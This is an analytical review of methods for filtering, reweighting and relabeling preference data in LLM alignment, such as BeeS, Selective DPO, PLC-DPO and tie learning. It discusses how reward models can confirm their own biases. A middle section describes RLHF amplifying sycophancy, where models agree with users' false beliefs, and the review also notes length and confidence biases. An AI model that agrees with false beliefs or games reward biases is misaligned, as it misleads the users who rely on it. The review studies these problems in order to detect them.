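Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, go further and discard most of the human labels. Their method, Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization, has three steps:

1. Train a small reward model on a fraction of the human-labeled pairs, usually 30%.
2. Have it score both responses in every remaining pair and label the higher-scored one as chosen, without using the human label.
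3. Train a larger model on these new labels, multiplying each pair's loss by 2(σ(gap) − 0.5), where the gap is the small model's score for its chosen response minus its score for the other.

The weight is 0 when the gap is 0, 0.10 when it is 0.2, and 0.76 when it is 2, and it approaches 1 as the gap grows. Ties therefore have little effect. For example, an HH-RLHF pair in which both responses are "You're welcome" gets a weight of 0.03.

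The small models, which had 125 million to 500 million parameters, agreed with the human labels on only 63–69% of the HH-RLHF pairs they relabeled and reversed the rest. The larger models still did well. The table gives their Gold Reward Accuracy, the share of test prompts on which a separate reward model scored the trained model's response above that of its fine-tuned starting model. "All human labels" means ordinary DPO on the full dataset, and the weighted method used 30% of the labels.

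| Dataset | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, weighted | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| HH-RLHF, combined | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The weighted method won seven of the eight comparisons. With 20% of the labels, it scored 70.3% on HH-RLHF, against 69.7% with the full set. This 0.6-point lead is too small to show that 20% of the labels is better than all of them, because each result comes from a single training run. In related experiments, scores on different parts of the test set had a standard deviation of 1 to 5 points. The average leads with 30% of the labels, 2.4 points for OPT and 5.5 for Qwen, are more convincing.

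The starting models differ too, because the researchers first fine-tuned each one on the responses its own labels marked as chosen. If they compared each trained model with its own starting model, a weaker starting model would make a high score easier to reach. The weighted method also generally won in another set of experiments that used GPT-4 as a judge.

The gain seems to come more from the weights than from better labels. When Afzali and colleagues trained 13- and 14-billion-parameter models with DPO on one fixed set of pairs, the averages across three datasets were:

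| Labels | OPT-13B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.4% | 73.7% |
| Small model, unweighted | 57.9% | 74.8% |
| Small model, weighted | 60.3% | 75.6% |

Relabeling alone made little difference. A useful further control would keep the human labels and add only the weights. If that worked as well as relabeling and weighting together, there would be no reason to think the small model had corrected any wrong labels.

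A pair can also get high confidence without having a clear winner. In one pair, the user wanted to get away with not paying taxes. One response was "You can download it from your browser", and the other gave a link and promised more information. Neither makes sense as an answer, but the small model reversed the human label with a weight of 0.9999.

The method also depends on the pairs resembling those the small model learned from. A 3-billion-parameter model that generated new responses throughout training scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF when the small model judged those responses, and 85.3% when a dedicated reward model judged them.

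### Three rules for which pairs to keep

Giving a pair zero weight is the same as removing it. Several researchers remove most of the data, but they disagree about which pairs to remove.

#### Keeping the largest margins

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, keep the pairs whose labels have the strongest support from models. They argue that random label errors shrink the estimated strength of preferences, while selecting pairs with large margins inflates it, so the two biases can offset each other. In the earlier trimming example, the same inflation turned a true gap of 1 into an estimate of 2.4. Their analysis doesn't show that the two biases will cancel exactly.

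Their method, BeeS, uses two scorers: a public reward model, and a 3-billion-parameter language model that they trained with DPO on 2,000 pairs from the dataset. The two scorers' margins were only weakly correlated. BeeS converts each margin to a number between 0 and 1, with every margin of −2 or lower becoming 0, and combines the two numbers as

p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

If both scorers give a pair's label 0.9, the combined value is 0.99, but if one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is only 0.5. A pair therefore ranks high only if neither scorer gives its label a very low value. Llama-3-8B trained on the 10% of UltraFeedback selected this way reached a length-adjusted win rate of 19.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.3% for the full dataset and 12.3% for a random 10%.

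#### Dropping difficult pairs

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) remove pairs with a high held-out loss. They split the dataset in half, train a model on each half with DPO and measure its loss on the other half. They do this three times and average each pair's losses. Their method, Selective DPO, then trains on the half of UltraFeedback with the lowest losses, starting with the lowest. They report AlpacaEval 2 win rates 9–16% higher than with standard DPO. However, they chose the cutoff using reward-model scores on the same benchmark's prompts, so the reported gain is probably somewhat too high.

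They argue that the removed pairs are mostly too hard for the model rather than mislabeled. Models learned the pairs in much the same order across different training subsets and model families, which suggests that difficulty is a property of the pair. But a flipped label would also be consistently hard to predict.

To test for mislabeling directly, they reversed the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest losses in a small, high-quality dataset. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. This shows that most of them were not mislabeled, though a minority could have been. If a quarter had been mislabeled, for example, reversing them all would have left three quarters with wrong labels. Wang and colleagues reversed a much narrower band of a noisier dataset, and that helped.

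Their experiment on model size is better evidence for the capacity explanation. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, and flipped labels should not become useful just because the model is larger. But a larger model may also rank the pairs more accurately and place the real errors closer to the end of the list, which would also raise the best share.

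#### Keeping the smallest margins

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping the pairs that the other two methods would mostly remove. They score pairs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that has already been through preference training, and keep the 10% with the smallest margins. They reason that a model learns more from these pairs, because a pair changes the model less as its positive margin grows.

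They tested the selected pairs on four datasets by training reward models and, separately, training language models with DPO. The table gives reward-model accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of labeled comparisons, and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Accuracy, smallest 10% | Random 10% | Full set | Win rate, smallest 10% | Random 10% | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
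| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs worked better than a random subset every time. For reward models, though, the full set gave higher overall accuracy on three of the four datasets, and selection lowered accuracy on Skywork's reasoning questions from 83.5% to 61.4%.

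### Is the conflict real?

Part of the disagreement comes from using "difficult" to mean different things. A pair with a margin of 0.2 is close to a tie and has a loss of 0.60. A pair with a margin of −5 has a loss of 5.01, because the scorer assigns a high probability to the label being wrong. Qi and colleagues' argument is about pairs like the one at 0.2, while a filter on high loss removes the pair at −5 first.

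Their selection rule doesn't follow their argument, however. In the theory, they set negative margins aside as a sign of reversed preferences, but they rank pairs by the signed margin rather than its distance from zero, so the rule selects a pair at −5 before one at 0.2. Since loss falls steadily as the margin rises, this order is the exact reverse of the one Gao and colleagues' method would give with the same scorer.

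Deng and colleagues tested the difference most directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs at a time, taken from the top, middle or bottom of the margin ranking, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. "DPO margin" refers to the scorer trained on a sample of the dataset.

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
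| Reward model, largest positive | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward model, near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward model, most negative | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| DPO margin, largest positive | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| DPO margin, near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| DPO margin, most negative | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

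The most negative pairs did far worse than the near-zero ones in every comparison, so a selection rule should not treat the two groups alike. The near-zero pairs did somewhat worse than random ones, which is evidence against the idea that small margins are especially valuable. But this group contains margins from −1 to 1, and small positive margins might do better on their own. Large positive margins were not always best either, since the pairs with the largest DPO margins did worse than random pairs on the Reddit summaries.

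Pairs with high held-out loss are not necessarily hard to learn. The training loss fell as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, but stayed high on the near-zero pairs. A model can thus easily learn strongly contradicted labels when it trains on them alone, presumably because they consistently follow the reverse of the usual rule.

These results make the success of Qi and colleagues puzzling. The reward models in the earlier audits contradicted 21–37% of human labels. If Qi and colleagues' scorer contradicts even 10% of a dataset's labels, every pair they selected has a negative margin. Yet reward models trained on those pairs reached 71–76% accuracy, which would be impossible if most labels were backwards.

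One explanation is that the scorer agrees with nearly all the labels, so the selected pairs mostly have small positive margins. Another is that its negative margins are weak evidence of which response is better. It was trained separately, whereas the held-out models of Gao and colleagues learned from the dataset itself, so their negative margins show that a label conflicts with the other labels. Counting the negative margins among the selected pairs would help decide between these explanations.

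Qi and colleagues' results suggest a problem with the pairs that have the very lowest margins. On SHP, accuracy was 62.8% with the lowest 5% of margins, 70.6% with the lowest 10% and 71.1% with the lowest 15%. Too little data is unlikely to explain the poor result at 5%, because that subset had about 19,000 pairs, three times as many as the UltraFeedback subset that reached 73.3%.

Their comparison with Selective DPO doesn't settle the conflict. Small-margin selection did better, but they limited every method to 10% of the data, while Gao and colleagues recommend keeping about half. Keeping only the easiest tenth may leave too little to learn. Similarly, Wang and colleagues did not get their best reward model from the strongest tenth alone. Deng and colleagues' comparison with a "low-gap" method is no more decisive, because that method measures how much the prompt helps a model predict each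 response, not the difference in reward.

The selection rules therefore do conflict, but the evidence is not evenly balanced. A strongly negative margin from a scorer trained on the dataset is a good reason to remove a pair. It is still unclear whether to keep pairs with margins near zero, and the answer may depend on model size and how much data remains.

### What a higher score can show

Beating the full dataset is weak evidence that a method removed bad labels, because random subsets sometimes beat it too. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, 2,000 random pairs beat the full set by almost 10 points on the Reddit summaries and by 2 points on UltraFeedback. In the DPO test by Qi and colleagues, a random tenth of Skywork also beat the full set. Random selection doesn't change the error rate on average, so those gains must have another cause, such as fewer training updates.

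A better comparison is with a random subset of the same size. BeeS beats the random subset on all three of its datasets, and small-margin selection does so on all four of its own. These results show that the scores help choose which pairs to train on. They don't show that the removed labels were wrong, because selection also changes the share of near-ties, the mix of topics and the typical length of the responses, and any of these can affect a win rate.

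The judge may also share the scorer's preferences. If both favor a confident tone, removing pairs where the rater chose the more cautious answer will raise the judge's scores, even if the rater was right. Using different models as scorer and judge reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since many models are trained on similar data.

Accuracy on held-out labels can favor a model that repeats the raters' mistakes, because those labels contain them too. When Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on the original validation labels, ordinary training reached a higher peak accuracy than the methods that reversed labels suspected of being wrong. The advantage disappeared on labels from GPT-4, and they concluded that the ordinary model had fitted the noise. Accuracy on GPT-4's labels, though, only measures agreement with GPT-4. Having several people relabel a sample of the removed pairs,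 without seeing the original labels or the scores, would test more directly whether those pairs were mislabeled.

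## Tests of whether a model confirms its own errors

A model used to identify mislabeled preferences can remove the evidence against its own mistakes. If it wrongly favors one kind of response, it will contradict correct labels that favor the other kind, and a method that relies on its predictions will discard, reverse or downweight those labels. The remaining data then agree with the mistake more than the original data did. Self-confirmation occurs when the next model is trained on these data and then used to check the labels again, so that the mistake grows with each round. Higher win rates don't rule out self-confirmation, because a judge with the same bias would prefer the resulting model's responses.

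### How correct labels can disappear

In an invented set of 100 response pairs, one response in each pair is much longer than the other. People correctly prefer the longer response in 60 pairs and the shorter one in 40. A reward model that uses only length learns a score gap equal to the log-odds, log(60/40), or 0.41.

A scorer biased towards length then flags as noise half of the 40 labels that favor the shorter response, and the developer discards them. The remaining labels favor the longer response by 60 to 20, so the next reward model learns a reward gap of log 3, or 1.10. If that model flags half of the remaining 20 labels for the shorter response, the ratio becomes 60 to 10 and the gap 1.79. The table compares this with other treatments of the same labels.

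| Treatment in each round | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard half of the labels for shorter responses | 0.41 | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| Reverse half of them | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Weight each label by the last model's probability for it | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| Discard a random fifth of all labels | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Reversing labels does more damage than discarding them, because each reversed label also adds a preference for the longer response. Weighting does less damage, but it adds 0.41 in every round and never converges.

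The usual checks would look encouraging even if a model were confirming its own errors. A model that always favors the longer response agrees with 60% of the labels at the start, 75% of those left after one round of discarding and 86% after two. These figures would be the same if the discarded labels had been real mistakes and the filter had repaired the data.

The loop depends on errors that follow a pattern and on repeated scoring by models trained on the filtered data. Discarding labels at random leaves the ratio at 60 to 40. A scorer that never changes can raise the gap to 1.10, but nothing would lead it to flag more labels in the next round. Most experiments with planted errors flip labels at random, which gives a model no consistent mistake to reinforce, so they provide little evidence about this risk.

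### Amplification without any filtering

Training a language model against a reward can amplify a bias even if every label keeps its full weight. In the example, a reward gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a longer response by e^(0.41/β), which is about 58 at β = 0.1. A language model that started with even odds would write the longer response 98% of the time. With the gap of 1.10 from the filtered data, the factor is about 59,000.

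In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that optimization makes agreement more common on a prompt exactly when the average of e^(r/β), where r is the learned reward, is higher among agreeing responses than among correcting ones. When optimization is weak, this condition reduces to agreeing responses having a higher average reward than correcting ones.

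To see how often real reward models meet this weaker condition, the researchers wrote prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. They sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more candidates, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average score and less common on the others.

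This amplification leaves the preference data intact, so a developer can still find the labels that count against the bias. A filter that discards those labels makes the bias harder to detect and correct. The loss can be large even if the labels are rare, because the analysis averages log-odds, not votes. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in eleven comparisons and correction 99% of the time in a twelfth, the average log-odds slightly favor correction. A scorer biased towards agreement would contradict the labels in that twelfth comparison most often.

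### Length skew in selected data

Even one pass through a filter can skew a dataset. Zhang and colleagues, who found conflicts among UltraFeedback's four quality ratings, compared ways of choosing 30% of the pairs for DPO. They labeled each pair by one randomly chosen quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. One selector trained a single reward model on all the labels and kept the pairs whose labels the model supported most strongly. Another trained a reward model for each quality and kept the pairs whose labels had support from the other qualities' models. Without a correction for length, both selectors strongly favored pairs in which the chosen response was much longer than the rejected one.

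The next table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the different selections. A selector that used the dataset's own ratings instead of reward models is a useful comparison.

| Training pairs | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15.2% | 21.1% |
| Random 30% | 14.7% | 19.6% |
| Single reward model | 19.6% | 23.3% |
| Dataset's own ratings | 18.9% | 25.4% |
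| Separate reward models, corrected for length | 21.0% | 26.1% |

The single reward model's selection beat the full dataset by 4.5 points before the length adjustment and by 2.2 points after it, so about half of its advantage depended on how the judge treated length. The adjustment also put the selection based on ratings ahead of the single reward model's, although this reversal didn't occur with Qwen2.5-7B.

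Despite the skew, the subset chosen by the single reward model still outperformed both the full set and a random subset after the adjustment. The skew also does not prove that the discarded labels were correct, because longer answers may often have been better. The experiment covers only the first half of the loop, in which a scorer shifts the data towards a feature it rates highly. To test the second half, researchers would have to score the original pairs again with the newly trained model and check whether the skew grows.

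### The loop in self-rewarding training

The full loop is easier to measure in mathematics, where researchers know the right answers but can hide them from the model. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose rewards are computed from their own answers. The model answers each question several times, and one common rule gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the majority and 0 to the rest.

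Suppose that 10 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, 4 give the right one, and 2 give other wrong answers. The majority rule rewards the 10 wrong attempts and withholds the reward from the 4 right ones, so 14 of the 16 rewards are incorrect. A softer rule, which rewards each answer with its share of the attempts, has an average error of 0.59, compared with 0.88 for the majority rule. If the majority had been right, the majority rule would have made no errors, while the softer rule would still have made some.

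Tan and colleagues track the loop with three measures:

- The noise rate is the average difference between the reward the model receives and the reward it should have received.
- The coupling rate shows how closely the rewards follow the model's own answers. It is 1 when they match what the model would have given itself.
- The skew compares undeserved rewards with missing ones, after allowing for how often the model is right.

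They varied these quantities separately by planting errors in the rewards of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning arithmetic. More noise slowed learning and eventually made it collapse. At the same noise rate, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Strong coupling helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. In ordinary self-rewarding runs, noise increased during training, and a growing share of it came from rewarding wrong answers.

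The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts at each problem.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Model judges its own answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of attempts that agree | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
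| Two models, with further corrections | 37.5% | 52.8% |

Training on the model's own verdicts left its performance well below where it started. Training on the majority vote raised average accuracy by 7 points, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once fell by almost 8. This suggests that training made the model more consistent but suppressed some correct minority answers. The correct labels for shorter responses disappear from the invented example in a similar way.

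Fixed preference data offer some protection that this setting lacks. A human label stays the same when the model's prediction changes, and ordinary DPO keeps training the model toward that label when the prediction is wrong. The protection weakens as a method gives the model's prediction more weight relative to the label. Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization uses a small model to replace most of the human labels, but only once, so the small model's errors cannot build up over repeated rounds.

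The coupling measure could be useful for preference data if researchers calculated it separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. In a dataset with planted errors, they could track how much weight the correct labels that the model contradicts lose during training. If these labels lose more and more weight, that would be direct evidence that the model is confirming its own errors. An average over all pairs can hide this problem, because a method may handle many easy pairs well while steadily removing correct labels of one kind.

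### PLC-DPO's safeguards

PLC-DPO is a useful test case because it can reverse labels using the margins of the model being trained. Cho and colleagues recognize that the model could confirm its own errors. Their safeguards include the warm-up, the confidence gate, the standardized margins and the frozen reference model that anchors those margins. Training doesn't send gradients through the weights for clean, flipped and tied labels, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing those weights directly.

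Each safeguard covers only part of the loop. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities keeps preferences the model had before training from counting as evidence about a label, but biases it learns from the labels still affect the margin. Blocking gradients prevents an immediate change to the example weights, but the updated model still computes the weights for the next batch.

The gate measures how decisive the weights are, not whether they are right. If the largest of the three weights is q, its value is

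[(q − 1/3) / (2/3)]^κ,

where κ is 0.8 in the default settings. After warm-up, the method multiplies this by a correction strength of up to 0.85. At full strength, the corrected loss makes up 28% of a pair's total loss when q is 0.5 and 75% when q is 0.9. The gate restrains an undecided model but gives a confidently mistaken one the most influence.

#### What happens without them

In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing both the warm-up and the gate lowered PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO over four benchmarks from 59.0% to 48.9%, slightly worse than making no correction at all. Removing the running average and spread instead lowered it only to 57.5%.

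The damage may come from the start of training. Because PLC-DPO divides the margins by their spread, it can magnify early differences that are tiny and mostly accidental. A minimum value for the spread limits this effect, but the first corrections may still have little to do with label quality.

On Qwen2.5-7B, however, PLC-DPO with no warm-up still averaged 57.9% over three benchmarks, close to the default version's 58.3%. This experiment kept the gate, which may have provided enough protection, and the larger model may have produced useful margins sooner. Warm-ups covering 3%, 15% and 30% of training gave 61.6%, 64.4% and 59.1%, with no clear trend. The evidence supports some form of restraint, but it doesn't show that the warm-up is essential. The drop to 48.9% also doesn't prove self-confirmation, because reversing good labels can do damage even if the errors don't grow over time.

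Cho and colleagues tested more directly whether early mistakes lock in later ones. They randomly flipped 20% of the labels and extended the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training. If early mistakes had locked in later ones, the longer warm-up should have improved detection, but the AUROC for finding the flipped labels barely changed, from 0.731 to 0.734. Even with the shorter warm-up, the first fifth of training contributed only 1.9% of the total correction, so early mistakes had little chance to spread.

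This is fairly good evidence against a runaway loop under random flips. It is much weaker evidence when the labels consistently teach a bias, and a longer warm-up would give the model more time to learn that bias. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margins may be misleading when the model and its frozen reference share systematic errors. A stronger test would flip some labels to favor longer responses, then compare how much weight correct labels lose when the shorter response is better with how much they lose when the longer one is better.

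### When the outside check is also the judge

Agreement with an outside model can show that a method is not just confirming its own errors. Cho and colleagues applied PLC-DPO to 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs with unaltered labels and compared its flip weights with a reward model's judgments. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels. The flip weights predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779 and tended to be larger when the disagreement was stronger.

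PLC-DPO did not train on this reward model's scores, so the agreement is evidence of a shared signal. But both models could favor the same superficial features, so the agreement doesn't show that the labels were wrong.

The reward model is also not independent of the paper's main results. Cho and colleagues cite the Skywork-Reward-V2 series for both the reward model and the judge of their win rates. They name the exact version only for the judge, so the two may be the same model or different models from that series. Either way, the check is partly circular. A method that reverses labels when they conflict with Skywork's scores will move the language model towards answers that Skywork scores highly, and its win rate under a Skywork judge should then rise. The AUROC and the win rates could both reflect the same bias.

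A separate evaluation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduces this concern. It compared responses from Qwen2.5-7B models with those of DPO on the 80 Vicuna prompts and 200 of the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

| Method | Vicuna, Skywork | Vicuna, Claude | AlpacaEval 2, Skywork | AlpacaEval 2, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-PO | 51.3% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 51.3% |
| ROPO | 71.9% | 55.0% | 58.9% | 56.5% |
| PLC-DPO | 76.9% | 61.3% | 61.4% | 56.8% |

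PLC-DPO still beat DPO when Claude was the judge, but its win rate on Vicuna was 61%, down from 77% with Skywork. Both judges saw the same Vicuna responses, so the difference comes from the judging. The researchers counted Claude's ties as half a win, which pulls results towards 50% and may explain part of the drop. Skywork may also favor some feature that PLC-DPO and ROPO both strengthen.

Across the 280 comparisons, Claude chose PLC-DPO over DPO 58% of the time, with a standard error of about 3 points, so the improvement over DPO is probably not due only to the use of Skywork as the judge. The advantage over ROPO is much less certain, since on AlpacaEval 2 it amounts to half a win in 200 comparisons. Claude may also share some preferences with Skywork. This check tests whether the results depend on one judge, but it doesn't test whether the reversed labels are correct.

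### What a second or frozen scorer adds

A second network's judgments may not be independent of the first's. In the invented example, suppose that each of two scorers flags half of the labels that favor shorter responses, and the developer discards a label only if both flag it. If the scorers' choices are independent, the developer removes 10 labels instead of 20, and the score gap rises to 0.69 instead of 1.10. If a shared length bias leads them to flag the same labels, the gap is 1.10 again. Even independent scorers skew the data, because neither flags labels that favor longer responses.

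Co-teaching checks each model against a second one that started from different random weights, which mainly helps with accidental errors. Tan and colleagues make their two models differ more by training them on different questions. In their ablations, removing the second model reduced accuracy more than removing any other component. Both models still start from similar knowledge, so voting may not catch a misconception they share.

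Freezing a scorer stops its mistakes from growing, but it adds no information and leaves existing mistakes uncorrected. A frozen scorer is most useful if it learned from other people's labels or another kind of data, because its errors are then less likely to match those of the dataset. One that learned from the same biased labels repeats their bias at a constant strength.

### Balancing length

Length balancing adds a human decision that response length should not determine which labels to trust. Zhang and colleagues applied it to the reward models that select pairs. They divided the training pairs by whether the chosen response was longer, then sampled the two groups more evenly. At a temperature of 1, their formula changes a 60–40 split to about 55–45, and lower temperatures make the split less even.

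They also subtracted a penalty, ρ times the length difference, from the score gap. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 11.7% with ρ = 0, 13.8% with ρ = 0.001 and 11.9% with ρ = 0.1. The improvement is hard to explain from the formula alone, because the method subtracts the same penalty in the training loss and when it uses the scores. A sufficiently flexible reward model could therefore cancel the penalty by raising its raw scores for long responses. The benefit presumably comes from limited training, during which the penalty acts as an initial preference for shorter responses.

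Discarding the same share of labels from both groups would be a simpler safeguard in the invented example. Removing a fifth of each leaves 48 labels for longer responses and 32 for shorter ones, and the score gap stays at 0.41. This prevents the filter from adding a length bias but preserves any length bias in the original labels.

#### Pressure can move to another bias

Correcting for length can also make a different problem worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. They used the same Skywork reward model used to evaluate PLC-DPO and ran each setting with four random seeds.

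With the strongest penalty, average responses shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a benchmark of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason for the higher confidence is that expressing doubt takes words and reward models tend to favor confident answers. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the shorter responses left out useful reasoning. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice questions would have considered the correction a success.

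Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish this substitution from a real improvement, even when the true quality of every response is known. The same corrected reward can affect different starting models differently, and the test responses don't show which effect will occur. Developers therefore need to examine the trained model's responses and measure several features, at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on mitigation, and none reported enough to confirm that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

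Their experiment changed a reward, but a length-balanced data filter could have a similar side effect. Even if length no longer affects which labels the filter keeps, the scorer can still favor labels that reward a confident tone.

### Pairs that are ties by construction

Developers can teach a model to ignore a feature by adding pairs of responses that differ only in that feature and labeling each response as better half the time. Unlike balancing, this adds new evidence about the feature's value when everything else is equal. In the invented example, longer responses may have won because they contained more information. Pairs with the same information at different lengths would let the reward model separate the effect of length from the effect of information.

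For a tie with margin m, the average push back towards zero has size σ(|m|) − 1/2. It is zero if the model already scores the responses equally and 0.38 at a margin of 2 in either direction. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks candidate ties by the size of the model's margin and trains on those with the largest margins. The paper proves, under a simplified statistical model, that this is the best selection rule that uses only margins.

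This method trains the model to reduce its margin on known ties, where a large margin is an error. A confidence filter treats a large margin as a reason to keep a label, and training on that label then increases the margin.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In the hotel task, quality depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but irrelevant details such as the building's age also predicted the better hotel in the training data. In the other task, the safe response was always better and usually contained more emojis. The test data reversed both misleading patterns.

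| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. These are strong results for controlled tasks, where the researchers could change a misleading feature without affecting quality. Removing emojis is easy, but shortening an answer often removes information too. If the shorter version is worse, labeling the pair as a tie teaches the model to ignore a real difference. Tie pairs also don't protect against a bias nobody has noticed, because the developer has to know which feature to vary.

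### New labels from people

Relabeling pairs tests a filter's decisions with evidence that did not come from the model. Suppose three people independently relabel the 20 pairs that the scorer flagged in the invented example, and each is right 90% of the time. Their majority will be right 97% of the time, so it should confirm about 19 of the 20 original labels and show that the filter was wrong to flag them. If the flagged labels had been real flips, the majority would overturn nearly all of them.

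This works only if the new raters don't share the scorer's bias. If each of them wrongly chose the longer response on 60% of these pairs, the majority of three would choose it 65% of the time, and adding more raters would make the wrong verdict look more certain.

A small clean set, like the one CleanRM uses to estimate error rates, also allows a simpler test of whether a model is confirming its own errors. A developer can compare how often the response with a given feature is preferred in the clean set and in the filtered data. This works only if the clean set's labelers don't share the bias being tested for.

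In the example, longer responses win 60% of the correct comparisons but 75% of those left after one round of discarding. With 100 clean labels for pairs of this kind, the standard error is about 5 points, so the 15-point difference would usually be detectable. The developer needs to draw these pairs at random from the original dataset, because a sample of the retained pairs would be skewed in the same way. This test needs far fewer labels than finding every flipped label, and it can show that a filter is distorting the data even when no one can tell which of its decisions were wrong.
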